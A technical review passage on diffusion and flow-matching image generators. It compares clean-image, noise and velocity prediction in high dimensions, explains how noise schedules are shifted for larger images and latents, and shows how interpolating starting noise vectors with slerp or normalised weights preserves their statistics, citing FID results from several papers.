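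Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Information Is Not Implementation*, describe the burden more generally. The ideal velocity is z/t − D(z)/t. They call z/t the pass-through term because it is a known multiple of the input, and it is present whatever the data look like. A clean-image network outputs only D(z), and the conversion formula supplies z/t. Clean-image prediction with a velocity loss is therefore velocity prediction with a fixed shortcut from input to output. Many older image generators are U-Nets, convolutional networks whose skip connections copy early values directly to late layers. These connections may be why those generators could predict noise without difficulty.

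### Tests on a spiral and on ImageNet

In *Back to Basics*, Li and He tested the argument on points from a two-dimensional spiral, randomly projected into a space of 2, 8, 16 or 512 dimensions. They used the velocity loss to train a five-layer network with 256 units per layer to output the clean point, the noise or the velocity. All three worked in two dimensions. Noise and velocity prediction worked poorly in 16 dimensions and failed completely in 512, while clean-data prediction still reproduced the spiral. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) finds the same contrast between predicting clean data and predicting a time-averaged velocity in models that generate in a single step.

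Two details of the spiral test don't fit the width argument. A network with 256 units is wide enough for 16 dimensions, so something else must cause the trouble at that size. The plots also show only the two coordinates of the spiral's plane, so noise left over in the other 510 directions can't be spoiling them.

The ImageNet test used a transformer, which cuts an image into square patches. It represents each patch by a token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Li and He's model, JiT (for "just image transformers"), divides an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 768 colour values each. Each token also has 768 numbers. As a control, Li and He trained the same network on images of 64 by 64 pixels, with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, or 48 colour values. The table gives FID scores after 200 passes through the data.

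| Image size and loss | Clean image | Noise | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels, image loss | 10.14 | 379.21 | 107.55 |
| 256 pixels, noise loss | 10.45 | 394.58 | 126.88 |
| 256 pixels, velocity loss | 8.62 | 372.38 | 96.53 |
| 64 pixels, image loss | 5.76 | 6.20 | 6.12 |
| 64 pixels, noise loss | 3.56 | 4.02 | 3.76 |
| 64 pixels, velocity loss | 3.55 | 3.63 | 3.46 |

At 256 pixels, only clean-image prediction works, whichever loss is used. At 64 pixels, all nine combinations of prediction target and loss work, and velocity prediction has the best score by a small margin. Training on higher or lower noise levels didn't make the other targets work at 256 pixels, where the best velocity score among four settings was still 96.53.

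The failure was already visible during training. On the same velocity loss, the velocity network's error was about 25% higher than the clean-image network's, and a single denoising step left visible artefacts. This difference is modest compared with the gap in FID, but the errors accumulate during sampling.

Each token and each patch has 768 numbers, so a token can just hold a patch's noise, and the limit on output dimensions doesn't apply. But the token also has to hold its position, the image's class and any other information the network has computed about the image. Chen and Zhou attribute the worse results at this width to the tokens' limited capacity as they pass from layer to layer.

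Li and He also tried a partial shortcut, modelled on EDM, in which the clean-image estimate is a multiple of z plus a multiple of the network's output. The true image is zero in the residual directions, so the network has to output noise there to cancel the noise in the first term. With the velocity loss, the FID was 35.49, much better than for velocity prediction but much worse than the 8.62 for predicting the clean image directly.

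Narrowing the network's input did no such harm. Li and He replaced the first layer with two linear layers that squeeze each patch through a bottleneck of fewer than 768 numbers. Bottlenecks of 32 to 512 numbers generally improved the FID, by up to about 1.3, and even a 16-number bottleneck didn't cause a failure. A 32-number bottleneck discards 96% of the directions in each patch. This would ruin noise prediction, because the network can't output noise it never received. If the discarded directions contain little except noise, losing them hardly affects clean-image prediction, because the noise carries no information about the image. The network can also infer detail from neighbouring patches, so the result doesn't mean that patches vary in only 32 ways.

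The same design worked with much larger patches. An improved version, still using tokens of 768 numbers, scored 4.37 on 256-pixel images, 4.64 at 512 pixels and 4.82 at 1,024 pixels, where each patch has 12,288 colour values. The noise was scaled up with the resolution. Clean-image prediction therefore still works when a patch has 16 times as many numbers as its token.

### The signal-to-noise objection

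Placing a spiral in more dimensions changes more than the number of dimensions. The spiral's total variance stays at about 0.9, but the total variance of standard noise is d. Martin, Gagneux and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Manifold Hypothesis*, point out that the signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls as d rises. They define it as

ρ = (total variance of the data)/(dσ₀²),

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the noise at t = 1, normally 1. In Li and He's test, ρ falls from about 0.46 in two dimensions to 0.0018 in 512.

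Martin and colleagues varied the dimension and ρ separately. Raising the dimension had little effect on any of the targets when they reduced σ₀ to keep ρ at 1. When they kept the dimension at 256 and set ρ to 0.01, 1 or 100, the ranking of the targets changed. Their network had 512 units per layer, twice the number of dimensions, so its width did not limit the output. The data stayed on the same two-dimensional plane, so low-dimensional data alone do not make clean-data prediction the best choice.

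They explain the effect one direction at a time. Each conversion formula supplies a known multiple of z, and the network has to learn the rest of the denoiser. For Gaussian data with variance λ in some direction, clean-data prediction leaves less to learn than noise prediction when the noise in that direction is stronger than the data, which means

t > √λ/(σ₀ + √λ).

With σ₀ = 1, the switch happens at t = 0.5 for λ = 1 and at t = 0.09 for λ = 0.01. For an empty direction (λ = 0) it happens at zero, so clean-data prediction is better at every noise level. Li and He's argument is the limiting case of this rule. Velocity prediction leaves the least to learn in a band around the switch, from t = 0.29 to 0.71 when λ = 1. Martin and colleagues tested the rule by training separate noise and clean-data networks on Gaussian data in 1,024 dimensions with very unequal variances. The noise levels at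 which one network overtook the other matched the formula almost perfectly.

The same calculation shows which directions a velocity network should keep if it has too little capacity for all of them. The variance it has to learn in a direction is

(tσ₀² − (1 − t)λ)²/(t²σ₀² + (1 − t)²λ),

which for an empty direction is σ₀². If we treat the spiral as Gaussian with λ = 0.46 in each of its two directions, then at t = 0.5 and σ₀ = 1 the formula gives 0.2 for a data direction and 1 for an empty one. A velocity network therefore lowers its loss more by reproducing noise than by learning about the spiral, which would explain why the spiral itself is lost. If ρ is kept at 1 in 512 dimensions, the figures become about 0.45 and 0.002, and the spiral takes priority.

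If the network drops a direction entirely, the final variance along it depends on the prediction target. When the network predicts clean data, its output in that direction is zero and the sampler removes all variation, which looks like missing detail. When it predicts velocity, a zero output leaves z unchanged, so the starting noise keeps its full variance σ₀² and looks like grain. Measurements on patches of CIFAR-10 images, with 144 of 192 directions withheld from the network, closely matched both predicted variances.

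Martin and colleagues also trained transformers on whole CIFAR-10 images, varying the input bottleneck and ρ separately. A narrower bottleneck at fixed ρ improved clean-image prediction relative to velocity prediction, and so did a lower ρ at a fixed bottleneck. The number of pixels stayed the same throughout, so bottleneck width and signal-to-noise ratio each have a separate effect.

### Targets that depend on the direction

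If the best target depends on the direction and the noise level, a network can use different targets for different combinations of the two. Martin and colleagues propose two such hybrids, both based on the data's principal components. The binary hybrid predicts clean data above the switching point in each direction and noise below it. The continuous hybrid computes the best linear estimate of the clean image from the data's covariance, and the network learns only the correction. In directions that the network drops, both hybrids give the generated data the correct variance λ, at least for Gaussian data.

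They tested the hybrids on 64-pixel face photographs with ρ between 0.001 and 1,000. Both stayed close to the better of clean-image and velocity prediction over the whole range. A simpler scheme that switched every direction at t = 0.5 didn't, so the dependence on direction matters. On 64-pixel photographs of bedrooms, a transformer with the continuous hybrid reached an FID below 60 after about 35,000 training steps, and clean-image prediction needed about three times as many. But an FID of 60 is poor. With a U-Net, the hybrids trained faster than velocity prediction but ended at about the same score.

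The continuous hybrid often produced a shapeless cloud on the spiral, because the best linear estimate is so bad there that the network has to undo it. The binary hybrid, which uses the covariance only to choose between targets, reproduced the spiral in every setting.

*Rethinking the Design Space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (Mukhopadhyay, Mai and colleagues, 2026) introduces MFlow, which lets the network learn the mixture instead. Its target is x − Mε, where M multiplies the noise in each principal direction of the patches by a learned number between 0 (clean image) and 1 (velocity). An earlier method, AsymFlow, sets this number to 1 in a few leading directions and to 0 in the rest.

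On ImageNet with a model of 953 million parameters, the FID was 1.82 for clean-image prediction, 1.79 for AsymFlow and 1.81 for MFlow. The three also nearly tied in text-to-image models with 1.1 billion parameters. Plain velocity prediction wasn't included in these comparisons, so the ties don't show that the target is unimportant in large models. AsymFlow's text-to-image model, for example, predicts velocity in only 8 of the 768 directions.

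MFlow learned to move more directions towards velocity prediction in a text-to-image model with 13 billion parameters (2.9 billion active at a time) than in the smaller model. One would expect this if predicting noise uses capacity that small networks can't spare.

### A penalty for empty directions

Jin and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Diffusion Model Predictions Through Dimensionality*, try to calculate the best target from the dimensions alone. They consider targets of the form

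u = wx − (1 − w)ε,

where w = 0 corresponds to noise, w = 1/2 to velocity and w = 1 to the clean image, up to sign and scale. (The paper writes k for this weight and d for the intrinsic dimension.) Their model is a single linear layer, and their data have variance 1 in each of k directions and none in the others.

The lowest possible loss has one part proportional to k and another proportional to the residual dimension. If t is uniform between 0 and 1, the second part works out as

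(d − k)(1 − w)²/8.

It vanishes for clean-image prediction. The sum of the two parts is smallest at w = d/(d + k), which is 0.99 for k = 30 and d = 3,072, and 1/2 when the data fill the whole space.

The penalty arises because the correct output in an empty direction is proportional to z/t, and one fixed matrix can't divide by a t that varies. At any single noise level the penalty would be zero, and an ordinary network, which receives t, can adjust the scale. The linear layer has d inputs and d outputs, so it is wide enough to pass on all the noise, and the penalty therefore does not prove Li and He's argument.

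Martin and colleagues raise another problem, which is that the calculation measures each target's loss in that target's own units, and the targets differ in length. The mean squared length of u is smallest at w = d/(d + k), so a network that always output zero would give the same optimal w. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues met this problem when they trained MFlow on the error in its own target. The model could reduce the loss just by removing noise from the target, and the FID rose from 3.66 to 4.88.

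Jin and Wang's experiments largely avoid the problem because their training procedure learns w along with the network and measures the error in the velocity. On ImageNet pixels, w rose from 0.5 to nearly 1 within 30 of 600 passes through the data. On an autoencoder's latents, it settled at 0.66. These results support the general trend but not the formula. For data of any variance, the formula becomes w = 1/(1 + ρ), which gives 0.8 for pixels with a standard deviation of 0.5, whatever the dimension. Learning w made almost no difference to image quality. The FID was 3.64 in pixels, against 3.66 for clean-image prediction, and 2.05 in latents after 64 passes, against 2.08 for velocity prediction.

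### High-dimensional latents

Latents used to be small enough for velocity prediction to work well. Newer systems use the features of large image-recognition networks as latents, with several hundred to a thousand numbers per token. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents*, studied the effect of tuning one such network, DINOv2-L, so that a decoder can reconstruct images more faithfully from its features. Each token has 1,024 numbers. Tuning reduced the number of principal components needed to account for 90% of the variance from 672 to 129.

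They then trained text-to-image models on both sets of features and measured the FID on captioned photographs.

| Features | Components for 90% of variance | Velocity | Clean features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L, original | 672 of 1,024 | 18.34 | not tested |
| DINOv2-L, tuned | 129 of 1,024 | 29.97 | 16.80 |
| MAE | 103 of 768 | 22.20 | 17.24 |

Tuning made velocity prediction much worse, although the number of dimensions and the generator stayed the same. Clean-feature prediction did better on the tuned features than velocity prediction had done on the original ones, so the tuned features are not inherently too hard to generate. The harm therefore seems to come from the larger number of nearly empty directions. The result would be stronger if clean-feature prediction had also been tested on the original features, because it might have helped there too.

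Each of the generator's tokens had 1,536 numbers, enough for all 1,024 directions, so a limit on output dimensions can't explain the gap. Feng and colleagues describe the problem as slow learning. Learning to predict velocity was slow even when they trained a model to reproduce a single image, a task that leaves very little to learn about the data. The text-to-image models all trained for 90,000 steps, so longer training might narrow the gap.

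### Drawbacks near the data

Clean-image prediction amplifies errors at low noise levels. Converting its output to a velocity means dividing by t, so at t = 0.01 an error of 0.01 in a colour value becomes an error of 1 in the velocity, as large as the noise. Martin and colleagues show that standard diffusion schedules have the same problem. Velocity prediction doesn't need this division, and an error in its output is multiplied by t in the implied image, which makes it smaller.

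Li and He never divide by less than 0.05, which limits the damage but makes the last steps of sampling slightly too short. With 50 equal Euler steps and a perfect network, the limit would leave noise of about 0.014 per colour value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps on a screen. The larger errors in the velocity also do less harm than their size suggests, because a final step without the limit produces exactly the network's estimate of the image, whose error is still 0.01.

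Another drawback is that the network has to reproduce the whole image even when the input is almost clean. A velocity or noise network can take the fine detail from the input and predict only a correction. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that images from JiT-type models have only about a fifth of the power of real photographs in the highest band of spatial frequencies, which carries the finest detail. MFlow had nearly the same deficit. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute the deficit to large patches without any local processing inside them. A small convolutional network added after training removed most of it without changing the FID, so FID is a poor guide to this kind of error.

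Noise prediction has its numerical problem at the other end, where sampling starts. In flow matching, converting the predicted noise to a velocity requires dividing by 1 − t, which is zero there. This probably contributes to noise prediction's FID of 372, compared with 97 for velocity prediction. The division can't be the whole cause, since noise prediction had an FID of 3.63 on 64-pixel images. The instability of noise prediction in blind models isn't a factor, because these networks receive t.

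### Dimension, width and signal-to-noise ratio

The total number of dimensions explains little by itself. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 dimensions, far more than any plausible k, yet all three targets work about equally well at that size. The failure at 256×256 appeared when the number of values per patch rose from 48 to 768 while the token width stayed at 768.

The average signal-to-noise ratio can't explain that failure, because it equals the variance of the pixels, about 0.25, and hardly depends on resolution. Unlike in the spiral example, adding pixels to an image adds signal as well as noise. Yet as resolution rose, velocity prediction went from 0.09 FID points better than clean-image prediction to 88 points worse. The ratio in individual directions may play some part, because neighbouring pixels are more alike at higher resolution, which leaves a larger share of directions with almost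 no signal.

Other architectures are further evidence that the network is the main limit. In the comparison by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, PixelDiT, a transformer that predicts velocity, reaches an FID of 1.61 on the same 256-pixel images with the same patch size, better than the 1.82 of the largest clean-image model they trained. PixelDiT has an extra pathway that works on individual pixels, so its patch tokens don't have to carry all the noise. The two models differ in other ways too, but velocity prediction clearly can work on these data.

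The signal-to-noise ratio matters most when the network is wide enough. It can explain why velocity prediction struggled with the spiral in 16 dimensions, where the network had 256 units and ρ was about 0.06. The results on tuned features fit the directional version of the argument, since the tuned features have many more directions with little signal.

Dimension and signal-to-noise ratio are also more closely related than the debate suggests. The total noise variance in the residual directions is (d − k)σ₀², and a noise or velocity network has to reproduce all of it. Adding empty directions or strengthening the noise increases this total. Martin and colleagues kept it nearly constant by holding ρ at 1, so their test shows that empty directions do little harm if the noise in them is weak enough. With the usual σ₀ = 1, each empty direction adds 1 to the total variance.

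For transformers with large pixel patches, insufficient width relative to patch size probably accounts for most of the difference between an FID of 9 and one of 97. With enough width, the signal-to-noise ratio in each direction largely determines which target is easier to learn, and the differences on small images are slight at ordinary noise scales. Separating these two effects more exactly would require training velocity models on the same 768-number patches with progressively wider tokens, which none of these experiments did.

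## Choosing noise levels when the dimension changes

Noise levels that work for small images often fail for large ones. One reason is that a shell's radius grows as √d while its thickness stays the same, which affects how closely the levels must be spaced. Another is that in a larger image a smaller share of the noise falls in the directions of the image's content, so the same σ hides less of the picture.

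### Overlapping shells

Early score-based models used a fixed list of noise levels. The sampler took a few steps at the highest level, each time moving along the score and adding fresh noise, and then continued at the next level down. Just after each switch, the sample still contains more noise than the network's training examples for the new level. If the shells of the two levels don't overlap, the network receives inputs unlike any it was trained on at that level.

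Song and Ermon (2020), in *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models*, turned this into a rule. They assume that the dataset is a single image, placed at the origin, and consider two neighbouring levels, σ and γσ, with γ above 1. The direction of the noise is uniformly random at both levels, so only the lengths differ. At the lower level the length has mean σ√d and standard deviation σ/√2, and at the higher level both are γ times as large. Let C be the fraction of lower-level samples whose length is within three standard deviations of the higher level's mean. Measuring lengths from the lower mean, in units of the lower standard deviation, gives

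C = Φ(√(2d)(γ − 1) + 3γ) − Φ(√(2d)(γ − 1) − 3γ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. The noise level σ has cancelled, so the same ratio γ works everywhere and the levels form a geometric sequence.

Song and Ermon recommend a C of about 0.5. The first term is then almost exactly 1, so the second must be 0.5, which means that √(2d)(γ − 1) = 3γ. Solving for γ gives

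γ = 1/(1 − 3/√(2d)) ≈ 1 + 3/√(2d).

The ratio therefore approaches 1 as d grows, and is 1.040 for d = 3,072. In three dimensions the shells are so thick that the higher level's range reaches zero, so no ratio is too large.

The model that Song and Ermon were improving had ten noise levels from 1 to 0.01, each 1.67 times the next. For a 32 by 32 image, a typical sample from one level was about 52 standard deviations too long for the next. The new rule is still lenient, since at a ratio of 1.040 a typical sample is about three standard deviations too long just after a switch to the next level.

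"Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models" sets the highest noise level to the largest distance between any two training images, so that a sample can move from the neighbourhood of any image to that of any other. For CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 1, this is about 50. Going from 50 down to 0.01 in ratios of 1.040 takes 219 levels. The paper uses 232, which corresponds to a C of 0.57.

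| Images | d | Highest σ | Levels | Ratio | Steps per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 50 | 232 | 1.038 | 5 |
| CelebA, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 90 | 500 | 1.018 | 5 |
| Churches, 96 × 96 | 27,648 | 140 | 788 | 1.012 | 4 |
| Bedrooms and towers, 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 190 | 1,086 | 1.009 | 3 |
| FFHQ, 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 348 | 2,311 | 1.005 | 3 |

The new model produced convincing pictures at 256 by 256 pixels, while the old one failed completely above 96 by 96. The FID scores on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. They improved from 29.8 to 10.87 with a final step that removes the last noise of 0.01, but worsened from 25.32 to 31.75 without it, even though noise of 0.01 is practically invisible. Song and Ermon tested the spacing rule only in combination with a higher starting noise level and new step sizes, so its own contribution is unclear.

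### Why fifty steps are now enough

The spacing rule is now mainly of historical interest. At 256 by 256 pixels, Song and Ermon's sampler needed 6,933 network calls. The model in *Back to Basics* generates images of the same size in 50 steps of a Heun solver, or about 100 calls.

Two changes made this possible. Current models train on noise levels drawn from a continuous range, so there are no gaps between shells. Their samplers also reduce the noise in the sample before asking the network about the next level. A deterministic step from σ to 0.85σ, for example, puts the sample on the new shell. The ratio between these levels is 1.18, and at d = 3,072 a sample that kept its old noise would be 14 standard deviations too long. What limits the step size now is how much the network's estimate changes along the way. (Samplers without a schedule avoid the problem differently, by measuring the noise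 as they go.)

### Larger images need more noise

In the table above, the highest σ is nearly proportional to the side length of the images because the distances between images grow as √d. The other noise levels should grow too, as we can see by enlarging an image.

Suppose we enlarge a 32 by 32 image to 64 by 64 by copying each pixel into a 2 by 2 block. The Euclidean length of the image vector doubles, and so does that of the noise vector at a given σ, so the ratio of their lengths stays the same. But the enlarged images still vary in only k directions, and the part of the noise in those directions still has length σ√k, so the image is now twice as strong relative to the noise that can hide it.

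A network can average the four pixels of a block, which have the same true colour and independent noise. The average keeps that colour and has a noise level of σ/2. The enlarged image at noise level σ is therefore as easy to recognise as the original at σ/2, and it needs a noise level of 2σ to be hidden as well as the original at σ. In general, representing the same content with m numbers instead of n requires multiplying σ by α = √(m/n).

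In flow matching, σ corresponds to t/(1 − t), so multiplying it by α changes the noise fraction from t to

αt/(1 + (α − 1)t).

With α = 2, a noise fraction of 0.5 becomes 0.67, and with α = 4 it becomes 0.8. Pure noise and clean data are unchanged, so this *shift* only affects how often training and sampling use each noise level in between. *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (Esteves and Makadia, 2026) cites a theoretical result that a suitably weighted training loss depends only on the highest and lowest noise levels. The levels in between still matter in practice because training is finite and samplers take few steps.

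*Simple diffusion* (2023) derives the shift by considering networks that average neighbouring pixels internally, as in the block example. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, considers an image in which all n pixels have the same value. The best estimate of that value from the noisy pixels has a standard error of t/((1 − t)√n). Setting this error equal at two resolutions gives the formula above.

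Real images aren't constant, as the paper acknowledges, so its developers chose α by asking people which pictures they preferred. For a model trained at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, people strongly preferred pictures made with values above 1.5, with smaller differences among the higher values. The developers settled on 3, while the formula gives 4 relative to the 256-pixel images used in earlier training. The study varied α only during sampling, but the developers then used 3 in training as well.

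Li and He follow the formula exactly. They double the noise at 512 pixels and quadruple it at 1,024. Apart from the scale of the network's input, this is equivalent to shifts of 2 and 4. They don't report results without this scaling, but at 256 pixels they trained the same model with four distributions of noise levels. The FID was 14.44 with a median noise fraction of 0.50, 9.79 with 0.60, 8.62 with 0.69 and 8.99 with 0.77. More noise helped up to a point, but it didn't make noise prediction work.

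The highest noise level needs separate attention in older models whose schedules stop short of pure noise. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes this problem in the image generator SDXL, which had the same highest σ, 14.6, as a predecessor that made smaller pictures. SDXL's latents for a 1,024-pixel image have 128 by 128 positions, and averaging over all of them reduces noise of 14.6 to 0.11. Even the noisiest training examples therefore reveal the average of each latent channel quite accurately, but sampling starts from pure noise, which contains no such information. This may be why large features such as limbs close to the camera could lose coherence. Doubling the highest σ fixed this in the paper's example. The paper recommends doubling it whenever the side length doubles, but calls this an upper bound because the rule assumes that the larger image contains nothing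 new.

The effect reverses when a model generates images smaller than those it trained on, because the same σ then hides more of the image. *NoiseShift* (2025) corrects for this without retraining. It keeps the sampler's schedule but gives the network a different noise level, calibrated once for each resolution.

### From pixels to channels

A latent can also grow by holding more numbers at each position. Zheng, Ma and colleagues extend the shift to this case in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025). Their latents are features from an image-recognition network. A 256×256 image has 256 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers in total. Older latents for images of this size have 4,096 numbers, so the formula gives α = √48, or about 6.9.

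If t is uniform before the shift, half of the training examples have a noise fraction above 0.87 after it, compared with an eighth without the shift. The shift lowered the FID on ImageNet from 23.08 to 4.81 after 80 passes through the data. *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar benefit on two tests of how well pictures match their prompts, with scores rising from 23.6 to 49.6 on GenEval and from 54.8 to 76.8 on DPG-Bench.

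These effects are very large, but both ablations compare the formula's value only with no shift. They show that the old schedule was badly wrong for these latents, but they don't show that 6.9 is the best value. Li and He's 256-pixel images also consist of 196,608 numbers, and their best setting corresponds to a shift of only 2.2 from a median of 0.5, and 3.3 was slightly worse. The comparison is rough because the two models have different prediction targets and training setups, but it gives no reason to think that d alone determines the best shift.

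### How much of the added dimension is new

The block argument assumes that k stays fixed while d grows. Suppose instead that k can change, that each coordinate has variance v on average, and that the data vary equally in all k directions. The total variance is vd, so each of those directions has variance vd/k. The noise has variance σ² in each, and keeping the ratio between the two constant requires

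σ ∝ √(d/k).

If k stays fixed, this is the usual rule. If k grows in proportion to d, no shift is needed. Enlarged photographs are in between, because they repeat the coarse content of the small version and add some detail. *Fractals made Practical* (2026) gives a related condition for the resolution shift: the largest variance in any direction of the image patches grows with the square of the side length.

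Extra channels are a less clear case than extra pixels. The features that Zheng and colleagues use are far from redundant within a token, since Feng and colleagues found that 90% of the variance takes 507 of the 768 principal components. This seems to be evidence against a large shift, but the measurement treats each token separately and doesn't capture redundancy between tokens. Neighbouring parts of a picture tend to have similar features, which may explain why the shift helps so much.

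Two encoders with the same number of channels can also differ greatly in how many components hold most of their variance. Tuning DINOv2-L for reconstruction cut the number of components needed for 90% of the variance from 672 to 129, but the formula based on d gives the same shift before and after tuning. Setting k to these counts in √(d/k) gives about 2.3 times as much noise after tuning. That figure is only a rough guide, since the variance isn't spread evenly over the components.

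The same uncertainty arises outside images. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) applies the shift when a model predicts more future frames, because each frame adds noise dimensions. Later frames repeat much of the earlier ones but also contain new events, so the full factor is probably too large. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) finds that the best shift for a language model that works on latents changes with the latent dimension. It takes this as a sign that the coordinates share information about the text's meaning, since the best shift would stay the same if they were independent and alike. Even at a fixed dimension, the best shift changes with the amount of noise the autoencoder adds.

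### Schedules based on measured variances

Shi, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *World-R0*, replace the number of channels with a measured quantity. They calculate the variance of video features along each principal direction and count the directions with at least a thousandth of the largest variance. With N tokens and C′ such directions, their shift is

√(N·C′/4,096) × (standard deviation of log₁₀ of the variances).

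The formula's two factors can change the shift in opposite directions. When the variance is concentrated in few directions, the count C′ is small, which lowers the shift, while the second factor raises it because the variances are uneven. The net effect depends on the data. The rule σ ∝ √(d/k) would raise the shift, and one of the paper's own experiments supports raising it. In that experiment, noise was added to two sets of features with the same average variance, and a linear estimator reconstructed them. At a noise fraction of 0.7, the error was 51% of the variance for the more concentrated features and 66% for the others. Concentrated features need more noise because they can still be reconstructed at higher noise levels.

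Shi and colleagues call the correction empirical and report that it works better than the default. It gives shifts between 6.9 and 8.7 for their three video datasets. The uncorrected formula gives about 18 if N counts the tokens in the whole clip. If N counts only the tokens in one time step, the formula gives 8, and the correction is small.

Esteves and Makadia derive a separate noise schedule for each image from its power spectrum, which measures the image's strength at each spatial frequency, instead of using a single shift. Low frequencies describe broad shapes and high frequencies describe fine detail, while white noise is equally strong at all frequencies. The highest noise level is a fixed multiple of the image's power at the lowest frequency, enough to hide the broadest shapes. The lowest noise level is a small fraction of the power at the highest frequency, so it barely disturbs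 the finest detail.

This choice explains what is right and wrong about the resolution shift. Doubling the side length multiplies the power at each existing frequency by four, so the highest σ has to double, as in the block example. But the power of natural images falls roughly as one over the frequency squared, so at the new highest frequency, twice the old one, the factor of four cancels and the lowest σ can stay where it was. The range of useful noise levels gets wider, whereas a shift moves every intermediate level upwards. *Simple diffusion* acknowledges that its shift delays fine detail until late in sampling, and suggests blending a large shift with a smaller one to compensate.

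The model has no image to measure a spectrum from when it starts generating, so a small additional model first samples a plausible spectrum for the requested class. Esteves and Makadia compared their schedules with a hand-designed one on almost the same network.

| ImageNet size and model | Hand-designed: steps | FID | Per-image: steps | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels, small | 512 | 1.62 | 160 | 1.43 |
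| 256 pixels, small | 512 | 1.68 | 256 | 1.42 |
| 512 pixels, small | 512 | 2.19 | 256 | 1.79 |
| 128 pixels, large | 512 | 1.30 | 160 | 1.30 |
| 256 pixels, large | 512 | 1.37 | 256 | 1.32 |
| 512 pixels, large | 512 | 1.53 | 320 | 1.45 |

The gains are clear for the small model and slight for the large one, apart from the savings in steps. The schedule did not need retuning between resolutions, but the loss weighting and guidance settings did.

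Most of the improvement came from adapting to individual images. With the small model at 256 pixels, using the median schedule for every image gave an FID of 1.61, compared with 1.42 for a separate schedule for each image. The curve between the highest and lowest noise levels also mattered. A standard cosine curve with the same endpoints scored 1.98, worse than the hand-designed schedule. The best curve was an average of one that concentrates on broad shapes and one that concentrates on detail, each of which scored above 5 when used alone. Esteves and Makadia derive the endpoints from the spectrum but describe this average as a heuristic, so the theory does not yet determine how to distribute the steps between the endpoints.

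## Interpolating and optimising the starting noise

When the sampler is deterministic and the prompt is fixed, the starting noise vector alone determines the picture. People therefore mix the vectors that produced two pictures to get a picture in between, or adjust one vector until its picture fits the prompt better. Either edit can produce a vector unlike any the network received in training.

### The midpoint of two noise vectors

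SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL that generates an image in a single step, starts from a vector of d = 16,384 random numbers. The length of such a vector is about 128, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If we average two independent vectors, each coordinate of the average has variance 1/2, so its length is about 128/√2, or 90.5, which is 53 standard deviations too short.

In general, the midpoint is (√2 − 1)√d standard deviations too short. In three dimensions this is less than one standard deviation, so the problem is not noticeable. In 16,384 dimensions, even a mixture of 90% of one vector and 10% of the other is 17 standard deviations too short. Averaging more vectors shortens the result further, since the average of K independent vectors has length √(d/K).

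The resulting pictures are useless. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, mention all-green images as a typical result. When they mixed the starting vectors of five sports cars without correcting the length, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced no cars at all. Both it and Stable Diffusion 3 produced visually the same image for every mixture. The network probably removes too much noise, because the midpoint is Gaussian noise with σ = 0.71 but the sampler passes σ = 1 to the network.

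### Spherical interpolation

*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) proposed following the surface of the sphere instead of cutting through it. White worked with earlier kinds of generator and used a 100-dimensional Gaussian as his example, where the midpoint's length is only about four standard deviations below the typical length. Even so, images near the middle were weak on straight paths but not on curved paths between the same endpoints.

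The formula comes from computer animation. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both have length R and the angle between them is θ. Let e₁ be the unit vector along x₁, and e₂ the unit vector perpendicular to it in the plane of the two, so that x₂ = R(cos θ·e₁ + sin θ·e₂). The point on the arc at an angle vθ from x₁ is R(cos(vθ)·e₁ + sin(vθ)·e₂). Replacing e₁ and e₂ by x₁ and x₂ gives

y = [sin((1 − v)θ)/sin θ]·x₁ + [sin(vθ)/sin θ]·x₂,

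where v runs from 0 to 1. This is spherical linear interpolation, or *slerp*.

Independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. With θ = 90°, the two weights are cos(90°·v) and sin(90°·v). Their squares add up to 1, so slerp is a weighted sum that keeps the variance of each coordinate at 1. At the midpoint both weights are 0.71, compared with 0.5 in linear interpolation.

Real pairs of starting vectors are not exactly perpendicular, and at the midpoint the squared weights add up to 1/(1 + cos θ). Bodin and colleagues measured this sum for Stable Diffusion 3, where d = 147,456, and found it between 0.993 and 1.007 for 99% of pairs. Their proof that the sum tends to 1 uses an incorrect trigonometric identity, but the conclusion is right. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that slerp preserves the Gaussian distribution only in the limit of large d. If the starting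 vectors are uniform on a sphere, slerp preserves their distribution exactly, as *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (2018) points out.

### Combining any number of vectors

Slerp handles two vectors at a time. Bodin and colleagues give a rule for any number. If x₁, …, x_K are independent standard Gaussian vectors and the weights w₁, …, w_K are fixed in advance, each coordinate of the weighted sum has variance Σwₖ². Dividing by the square root of that variance restores it to 1:

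z = (w₁x₁ + … + w_Kx_K)/√(w₁² + … + w_K²).

The result is exactly standard Gaussian in any dimension. For an average of K vectors, the rule is to multiply by √K. People can also use it to explore a subspace spanned by a few vectors, such as a five-dimensional space of sports cars. The weights then depend somewhat on the vectors, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be exactly Gaussian, but the discrepancy is small because the vectors are nearly orthogonal.

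To test the rule, they took 50 photographs from each of 50 ImageNet classes and found a starting vector for each photograph by running Stable Diffusion 2.1's sampler backwards, a procedure called inversion. They then mixed vectors within each class and used a classifier to check whether the pictures generated from the mixtures still belonged to that class.

| Task and method | Correct class | FID |
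|---|---|---|
| Between two: linear | 3.9% | 199 |
| Between two: slerp | 64.6% | 42.6 |
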